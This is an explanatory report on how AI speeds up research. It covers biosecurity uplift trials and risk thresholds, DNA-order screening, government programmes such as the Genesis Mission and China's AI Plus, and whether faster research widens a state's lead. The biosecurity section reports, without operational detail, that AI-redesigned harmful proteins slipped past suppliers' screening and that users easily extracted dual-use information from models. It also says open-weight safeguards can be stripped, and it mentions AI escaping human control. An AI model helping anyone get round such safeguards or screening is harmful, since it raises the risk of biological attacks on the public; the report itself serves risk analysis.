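This doesn't prove that AI is useless to novices, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, but hardly with the fourfold gain from the computer tasks.

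Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show movements that text can only describe. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors.

A real attacker would face extra difficulties, since Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. But an attacker might keep trying for more than eight weeks, and today's models are much better than those of mid-2025. On a difficult virology test with images, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September 2026, while experts averaged 0.22. The test was done on a computer, so it doesn't measure how much newer models would help in the laboratory.

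### Experts and state programmes

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic has judged that its 2026 Mythos models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos is a version of its strongest model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the same assessment on both thresholds.

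Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. It was good at reviewing research and planning, but it made some estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, which is another reason experts may gain more from AI than novices. However, these judgments come from very few people. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

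*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes newer results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In one exercise, 16 participants had 16 hours to plan research on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is a task speed-up of 7.5, although nobody measured how long the work takes without AI. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but doubts that such exercises would give advance warning of a later model crossing that threshold.

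In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a natural one with only 11 genes. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. This shows that AI can write the whole genome of a simple virus, although trained scientists still had to build and test each design. Designing a virus that infects people would be much harder, and the team had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data.

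A state programme already has laboratories, skilled staff and time for testing, so it wouldn't face most of the problems that stopped Hong and colleagues' novices. AI could give it more of the rare expertise that CB-2 describes, and self-driving labs could let it test more designs. The limits on a state programme are largely political and military. International law bans biological weapons, a large programme is hard to hide, and a contagious weapon could infect the attacker's own population. Faster research does little to remove these limits, although a programme that needed fewer people might be easier to hide.

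### Screening DNA orders

Most biologists order DNA from companies instead of making it themselves. Many of these companies compare orders with databases of dangerous genes and check who the customer is. A novice or a small group would probably have to get past them, which makes these checks one of the few places where a defender can stop many attackers.

AI protein design can make DNA suppliers' screening less reliable, because a redesigned protein may do the same thing as the original while its sequence looks quite different. In a 2025 Microsoft-led study in Science, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer. They ran more than 70,000 variants through the suppliers' screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers worked with the developers to fix the programs before publishing the problem. The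 updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

The team made none of these proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. The study shows that this kind of defence can improve quickly, since a software update needs no clinical trial. But new design tools may require further updates, and a 3% miss rate is too high for software to be the only check.

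Anthropic also tests whether its models can design DNA that would pass screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. The company plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score predicts much about results in a real laboratory. Screening also fails if a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, and it offers little protection against a state that makes its own DNA.

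### Limits on models and data

AI companies can refuse to help with dangerous biology, but Anthropic points out that harmful requests are often hard to tell apart from useful ones. It therefore offers the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

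Strict safeguards also slow medical research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to avoid false alarms, but kept its limits on dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

It isn't clear how well such limits work against a determined user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models of mid-2025. Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, including on biology. OpenAI measured this without the additional filters it uses in its products.

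None of this helps much with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove their safeguards, and GovAI adds that language models can help them do it. Leaving dangerous data out of training, as the bacteriophage team did, is harder to undo, but people who have the data can train the model further on it. Limiting access to the most dangerous data would therefore protect against misuse of both open and closed models, but it would slow some legitimate research.

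### Can defence go first?

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an approach he called differential technological development. Whether protective technologies can get ahead depends partly on slow steps in their own development, such as clinical trials. Updates to screening software don't need trials and can reach suppliers quickly. Better outbreak detection, for example by analysing DNA in sewage, doesn't need them either. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means the response starts with an eighth as many people infected.

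Vaccines are much harder to speed up. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome. The US authorised it on 18 December, 11 months later. Instant design would have saved only a few days. AI could save more time if researchers used it before an outbreak to develop vaccines for whole families of viruses, and took those vaccines through early safety trials. The last trial still could not start until the new pathogen appeared, but factories could prepare in the meantime.

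AI can also make defensive expertise less scarce. Anthropic gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Specialists still noticed some technical problems that the model missed. Like an attacker's plan, these plans covered only the first step. Somebody would still have to breed and grow resistant crops.

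Letting vetted researchers use a stronger model is a practical way to give defenders a head start, but it ends once somebody else releases an equally capable model without the same limits. Attackers also still benefit as general models improve, because planning an attack takes largely the same skills as planning a defence.

Governments and the public may also react too slowly to use that head start. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare tenfold faster technological progress to a world where people are awake only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Defences that need new laws or large stockpiles, such as protective suits for essential workers, would have to be in place before research speeds up. Screening, detection and stockpiles can therefore be ready before the threat if somebody pays for them early, but vaccines against an unknown pathogen probably can't.

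### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's May and June 2026 forecasts of AI-driven harm more broadly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

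Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and biological weapons were not their main concern.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 if progress is slow, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then if progress is rapid.

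| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, both by 2050 and by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faster research, because AI that surpasses the best humans could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as by escaping human control. Such small probabilities are also hard to check because nothing comparable has happened yet.

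Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale could happen. Governments might also act sooner. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.

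## What are governments doing to speed up research with AI?

The Genesis Mission in the United States is the largest government programme for speeding up research with AI. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In its first year it has produced a shared computing platform and selected nearly 300 projects, but it has not produced a measured speed-up of a whole research programme. China, Singapore, Britain and the European Union also have programmes.

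### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump started the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order put the Department of Energy in charge because it runs 17 national laboratories with supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of data. The order provided no money, but it gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 240 days to review which laboratories could let AI direct their robots, and 270 days to test a first version of the platform on one challenge. The department must also report results to the President every year.

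The platform is supposed to spare researchers from dealing with each laboratory separately. According to CDO Magazine, they can sign in with their own institution's account to use leading AI models, agents that run simulations, and the laboratories' datasets, and they can connect their own tools. But Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, said in November 2026 that it would still take a huge effort to get existing datasets into a form AI can use (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

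In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges in its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The table shows one each for chips, biotechnology and materials.

| Challenge | What AI should do | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recentering Microelectronics in America | Help design materials, devices and manufacturing processes together | Leapfrog foreign chip technology (no figure) |
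| Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution | Link genes to traits, guide experiments and simulate production plants | Speed up industrial production "by orders of magnitude" |
| Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality | Predict, make and test materials in a closed loop | Cut time to market from years or decades to between months and a few years |

The biotechnology challenge is mainly about fuels and chemicals, which need no clinical trials, so a large speed-up is more plausible than it would be for medicines. The materials goal is much harder to believe, because the experts Scott and colleagues consulted thought the time to market could fall only from ten years to 6.6.

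In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest, worth $60 million over three years, is about building and running nuclear plants. Twelve larger awards, together worth $159 million, followed in October, and the total is now 297. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a project at Fermilab to design chips quickly for space and other extreme conditions, one at the University of Washington to design enzymes, and one in San Diego to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

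Most of these teams have had only a few months to work, so there are few scientific results to judge. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run and refine experiments by themselves. The October announcement includes praise for what the teams with larger awards have already demonstrated, but no figures for time saved.

### How much money is there?

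The published sums are hard to compare, and some of them may overlap.

| Sum | Source | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million (December 2025) | Department of Energy | AI models and a shared data cloud, largely at national laboratories |
| $293 million (2026) | Department of Energy | Projects on the challenges |
| More than $5 billion (July 2026) | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities |
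| $2.5 billion (November 2026) | Companies and other partners | Computing, access to models and other help |

Partners' commitments have grown quickly, and in July the Department of Energy (2026) put them at just over $800 million. But much of this help is in kind, and a company can set a high value on its own computing credits.

The $5 billion figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which doesn't separate new money from existing programmes. Zhang (2025) points out in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the department had opened some of the mission's earlier $320 million in awards to applicants as early as 2024, before the mission existed.

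Congress has been reluctant to add more funding. Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, which would support the Genesis mission, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would provide up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

### Can research productivity double in ten years?

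The executive order doesn't mention doubling. The goal appears in a press release that the Department of Energy (2025) published on the same day. Anything that doubles in ten years has to grow by about 7% a year:

$$2^{1/10}-1\approx 0.072$$

Officials don't always define the Genesis Mission's goal the same way. Gil wants to double the "productivity and impact" of an American research system that costs a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. The White House describes the goal as doubling research output. If productivity doubled but spending fell by a quarter, output would reach only 1.5 times its current level.

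Research productivity growth of 7% a year would reverse the trend in at least one of the three fields. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell by 6.8% a year. If that decline would otherwise continue, doubling productivity by 2035 would require AI to make chip research about four times as productive that year as it would be without AI.

In Jones's model, with the values used earlier (machines account for a third of research spending, and θ is −1), machines would have to become almost 70 times as productive at the tasks they already do for progress to double. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks humans do now, starting at the level of the people it replaced, a sixfold improvement would be enough. The goal is therefore within reach if AI agents can do a substantial part of researchers' work, but probably not if AI only speeds up simulations and data analysis.

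Asked in Congress how to judge the mission, Gil named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the AI models, and the number of scientists who use them. These measure the tools and their adoption, and nobody has said how the government will know whether the mission has sped up research. Adoption alone doesn't show that it has. In chip verification, most engineers say they use AI, but most projects still run late.

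Counting papers would be worse, because AI can write more papers without anyone discovering more. Approved drugs and marketed materials are much better measures, but they arrive too late. At the usual pace, a drug programme started with the mission would finish around the time the decade ends. The department could get an earlier answer by giving a random half of its teams access to the platform a year before the others and comparing how long each group takes to reach its milestones.

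The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the Genesis Mission in principle, also wants clearer measures. Its main criticism is that Genesis has 26 goals, whereas the Manhattan Project had one. The department's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly match those goals. IFP also argues that building a platform for all scientists is a different job from building tools for particular challenges, and that the department should choose which comes first. A few challenges have targets that outsiders could check, such as halving the time needed to build nuclear plants, but the chip challenge has none.

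One argument for spreading the money across many small projects is that they could reveal where AI will help most, which nobody knows in advance. But the department would learn this only if it measured each project's results in the same way. In July, the White House went against IFP's advice and presented a government-wide list of challenges that adds childhood cancer, drug discovery and data from space missions.

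The mission is also hard to reconcile with the administration's proposed cuts to other science budgets. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 7%. The office spends around $8 billion a year, so it would have lost roughly $560 million, more than the Senate's draft would now give Genesis. Members of Congress have also criticised proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejects reports that the department is diverting research funds to the mission.

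Such cuts could weaken the AI programme itself. IFP gives the example of AlphaFold, which learned from a public collection of protein structures that began at one of the department's laboratories, long before anyone could have trained an AI model on it. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, similarly argues in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio and can't replace the work of other agencies.

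### China's AI Plus initiative

In August 2025 China's government, the State Council, issued guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to bring AI into most parts of the economy and society. Science and technology come first among its six areas. The guidelines call for large AI models for science, smarter research facilities and open, high-quality scientific datasets. This is close to the American list, though China has no single programme like Genesis. The numerical targets in the guidelines are for adoption, not research productivity. New smart devices and AI agents are to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

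The Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI to lead a change in how research is done. They also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a few technologies, including chips, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

Neither document gives a sum for AI in science. A state-backed fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (around $8 billion), but it invests in the AI industry as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the $5 billion for Genesis.

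Chinese laboratories are already putting the policy into practice. Besides Peking University's robotic line for solar cells, Xinhua describes an automated catalyst laboratory that Beijing University of Chemical Technology built with industry. It also reports that GeneScientist, an AI system for plant breeding, has identified and validated dozens of previously unreported gene functions in crops such as rice and maize. That is a more concrete result than Genesis has announced. But Xinhua is a state news agency presenting selected successes, and it doesn't report how long the same work would have taken without AI.

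### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

Singapore's programme is small but unusually well aimed. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* that it has S$120 million and that its first eight projects became public in June 2026. One is a S$10 million laboratory run with the University of Toronto, which will run thousands of quick experiments to learn how to manufacture new materials. Brandon Sutherland of the university's Acceleration Consortium told Lee that the gap between what AI can predict and what people can make keeps growing. Tests in which laboratories often failed to make predicted crystals support this view. Another project aims to make the search for catalysts almost five times faster and cheaper.

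The British government published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million for fields that include materials, engineering biology and medical research. In the same month, the European Commission started a €107 million pilot called RAISE to pool computing power, data and researchers from different countries. Both are far smaller than Genesis, even if only part of the American money is new.

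### Computing, data, laboratories and industry

| | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | National laboratories' supercomputers and computing from companies | State supercomputers | A new AI supercomputer for climate and health research |
| Data | Large federal datasets, many not ready for AI | AI Plus calls for open scientific datasets | A laboratory that produces data on manufacturing |
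| Laboratories | Automated laboratories that scientists could use remotely (planned) | Robotic lines at universities | Joint projects with foreign universities |
| Industry | About 70 organisations in the Genesis consortium | Joint laboratories with companies | Universities and public institutes run most of the first projects |

The United States relies most heavily on private AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements with the Department of Energy. These agreements give scientists access to models the government could not easily build itself. IFP reports that China recently took the lead in conventional supercomputing, but that American companies have invested over $100 billion in new data centres for AI. Public money makes less difference in AI computing than in producing data that companies have little reason to share, such as failed experiments or manufacturing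 recipes. Singapore's materials laboratory is the clearest attempt to produce such data.

### The reasons officials give

Trump's order describes a race for "global technology dominance" without naming China, but American officials and lawmakers often name it. At a House hearing in July 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and was spending accordingly, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, argued that the administration's cuts strengthened China's position. Other American officials stress benefits at home. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that patients can't wait decades for discoveries to reach them.

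Chinese policy documents put more weight on development and technological self-reliance, and the AI Plus guidelines don't name the United States. Tan Chorh Chuan, a senior official in Singapore, spoke of making AI fundamental to research there.

Gil made the most dramatic case for speed in the December 2025 hearing, where he said AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that an adversary who adopted them first would be "1,000x better", not 10%. Single calculations do speed up by that much. But a rival whose simulations ran 1,000 times faster would still have to wait for factories to make its wafers and for patients to finish clinical trials.

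## Does faster research widen or narrow a state's lead?

Faster research reduces the time by which a leading state is ahead if its rivals speed up just as much, but its lead grows quickly if they don't. So far, anyone has been able to download AI models almost as good as the best ones within months of the best ones' release. In chips, drugs and materials, a state's lead therefore depends at least as much on how fast it can manufacture, test and adopt new products as on how good its AI is.

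### Two ways to measure a lead

Suppose state A is two years ahead of state B at the pace of research without AI, and AI then makes research four times faster in both states. B still has to make the same progress to reach A's present level, but this now takes six months instead of two years. A's technology is as far ahead of B's as before, but A will have it to itself for a much shorter time.

If only A speeds up, it makes eight years of ordinary progress in the next two years while B makes two. A's lead then grows from two years of ordinary progress to eight. If A works at speed *a* and B at speed *b*, and the lead starts at *L₀*, the lead after *t* years is:

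$$L = L_0 + (a-b)\,t$$

At its current speed, B would need *L*/*b* years to reach the level A has by then. The table shows the situation after two years.

| Speed of A | Speed of B | A's lead in ordinary progress | Time B needs to reach A's level | How long ago A was at B's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 4 | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 1 | 8 years | 8 years | 2 years |
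| 4 | 2 | 6 years | 3 years | 18 months |

Most published comparisons of AI models use the measure in the last column because it needs only past data. This measure can mislead when speeds change. If A becomes four times faster and B twice as fast, the measured gap falls from two years to 18 months, so B seems to be catching up even though A's lead in capability has tripled.

The lead in calendar time matters for anything that takes a long time to buy, build or deploy. Suppose state A needs three years to build factories for a new technology and state B needs two. If A finishes its research two years before B, its factories open one year before B's. If research becomes four times faster in both states, A's research lead shrinks to six months, and B's factories open six months before A's. Faster research can therefore make industrial capacity more decisive.

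The lead in capability matters more when a state can use a result immediately, such as a program that finds security flaws in a rival's computers. B may have the same program six months later, but by then A's program will have improved as much as it would in two years at the ordinary pace of research.

In the model, following is as hard as leading. In practice, B can often see which of A's approaches worked and skip the ones that failed, so it may move faster than A with the same tools.

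### What widens a lead

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026). China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

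Spending plans suggest that this gap will last. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

Davidson and Houlden's equation for AI software progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. With their median values, seven times as much computing power for experiments would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did all the research, the extra chips could also run more AI researchers, and progress would be more than three times as fast. These estimates assume that each country devotes the same share of its chips to AI research and that its companies work together. In reality, companies compete and repeat each other's work, so the advantage is probably smaller.

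User feedback could also help closed models pull ahead of open ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies could train closed models directly on this feedback. Companies usually see much less of it when their models run on other people's computers.

A company can also use its best model for its own research before releasing it. If it does so for three months and rivals match the model three months after its release, they are six months behind. But the company's lead doesn't automatically benefit its country, because American chip designers and drug developers gain nothing from a model that only its maker can use. This is one reason the Department of Energy has signed agreements with AI companies.

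### How far behind are open-weight models?

Any state can download open-weight models instead of paying to train its own, so these models narrow the lead of the state with the best closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability. An American closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

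Other tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including one in which models had to reason about photos of half-built furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both compare open-weight and frontier models on cybersecurity.

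| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 |

Part of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap better. None of the 17 measures how well a model designs chips or plans experiments, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

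All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the same level, so they could fail to show a growing lead in capability. There is some sign of such a lead on a different index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, when the leading model scored 58. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New American models came out in between, but the index sometimes changes its tests, which may account for part of the increase.

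A model that is a few months old is still very useful for most research. But a state that relies on open-weight models needs enough chips to run them, and running many copies as agents takes a lot of chips.

### Publishing, copying and theft

Published methods narrow the lead of whoever publishes them. Chinese companies release detailed technical reports with their models, while American ones have become more secretive, according to Chan. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, developed a cheaper way for a model to process long texts, and its competitor Z.ai adopted it. American companies can read the same reports, so this openness also helps the leader.

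Companies can copy a model without seeing its parameters by collecting its answers and training a weaker model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Chan considers the campaigns serious but doesn't think they fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own.

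She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying, though the company could have collected American models' answers before the defences improved or found ways around them.

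Theft could narrow a lead even faster. A state that stole the parameters of an unreleased model would have that model at once. The state would still need chips to run the model, and it would fall behind again unless it could improve the model or steal the next one.

### Does diffusion decide?

Being first matters less if the main benefits come from using a technology widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which are useful in many sectors. He argues that they change the balance of power mainly through diffusion, and that the state that spreads them most widely through its economy gains the most.

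Before the First World War, for example, German companies dominated the chemical industry, the most scientific industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States was better at spreading computers and stayed ahead. Ding thinks such outcomes depend less on a few brilliant scientists than on many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs.

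Chan describes a Chinese strategy that fits this theory. He says China's leaders care less about building AGI than about using AI in factories, hospitals and laboratories. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity that year, while American AI companies warn of a growing shortage of electricity for data centres.

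But these figures show that China can build and distribute things, which isn't the same as using AI productively. Many of the downloads are by foreign developers, including Silicon Valley start-ups, so Chinese models also speed up China's competitors. Ding found in a 2023 article that China did much better at innovation than at diffusion, since many of its businesses were slow to adopt tools such as cloud computing and industrial software. The theory therefore doesn't imply that China will win, and the AI Plus adoption targets don't yet show that it has overcome this weakness.

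The historical evidence comes from a few technologies that took decades to spread. AI could differ because it can do some of the engineering work needed to spread a technology. A factory that lacks engineers to adapt a new machine might use AI agents instead. The state with the best AI could then also spread it fastest.

Even so, the sizes of the two effects favour Ding's view for now. Suppose one state takes eight years to spread AI through its industry and another takes ten. The two-year difference is eight times as long as a three-month lead in models. The model lead would become more important if AI greatly accelerated its own development. At ten times the current pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a state could use that lead in software without waiting for new factories.

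### Chips

Chinese chip designers still depend heavily on foreign EDA software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together held 74% of the world market in 2024, according to TrendForce, which estimates that domestic tools met just over 10% of China's needs.

China is trying to close this gap. *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (TechNode, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Huawei presented a chain of connected Chinese EDA tools that it had tested on a real chip project. Two of the tools come from Phlexing, one to calculate how the wires affect signals and one to check whether the chip's power supply is reliable. Phlexing's chairman called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain, but he has an interest in saying so, and TechNode gives no details of the chip or of how the tools compare with American ones. Still, designers need tools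 that exchange data without errors, so a working chain is more useful than the same tools on their own.

Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, also uses AI agents. The company, which sells the tools, claims that they cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) ("Chinese EDA giant bets on agentic AI"). As with faster placement, saving three weeks once shortens an 18-month project by only about 4%.

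Agents are limited by the tools they run, and Empyrean's tools still have gaps. The company plans to pay about $32.9 million for control of Easy-Logic, which specializes in simplifying logic circuits (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). Its other recent deals are meant to strengthen verification, placement and routing (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). Verification matters most for speed because it is the longest part of a chip project. EDA tools are software, so AI could help China catch up much faster in EDA than in lithography, where engineers have to build and test precise machines.

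But better design tools wouldn't give China many more chips. Chan considers advanced chip manufacturing capacity its main near-term bottleneck. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

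If AI helped Huawei design chips that were twice as powerful without using more silicon, the 25-fold gap would shrink to 12.5-fold, provided Nvidia made no gains. According to Chan, Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. But the computing power the world adds each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly sixfold in two years. A fivefold increase over two years would therefore fall slightly short of that growth unless each chip also improved.

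The United States doesn't control all the slow steps. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the EUV machines with German optics. The American lead in AI chips therefore depends on supplies from allies and partners, no matter how good American design software becomes.

### Biotechnology

In 2025 the Belfer Center at Harvard University compared countries in five technologies, including AI and semiconductors, and placed the United States ahead of China in all five. The gap was smallest in biotechnology, where China is especially strong in drug production. An index like this depends on how its makers weigh factors such as funding, skills and production, so it doesn't measure how many months China is behind.

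With such a small gap, the speed of trials could easily determine who finishes first. The drug programme described earlier had four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If state A makes its laboratories four times faster, its programme takes seven years. If state B has weaker AI and makes its laboratories only twice as fast, but completes its trials in four and a half years, its programme takes six and a half years and B gets its drug six months before A.

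China may have an advantage of this kind in early trials. Its doctors can begin small studies of some new treatments with their hospital's approval, before a company applies to the national regulator for a formal trial, so the company can find out early whether a treatment seems to work in people. The formal route is no faster than in the United States, where a company can usually start a trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 calendar days. China's regulator has traditionally had 60 working days, although in 2025 it introduced a 30-working-day track for some innovative drugs.

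A large population doesn't guarantee fast recruitment, either. Rentosertib's small phase 2a trial in China took nine months to recruit its patients, although recruitment for more common diseases should be easier.

Each country's regulator also controls access to its own market. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial was run only in China, and asked for a trial in more countries. Fast trials in China therefore help Chinese patients first, and a company that wants to sell in the United States may have to run another trial.

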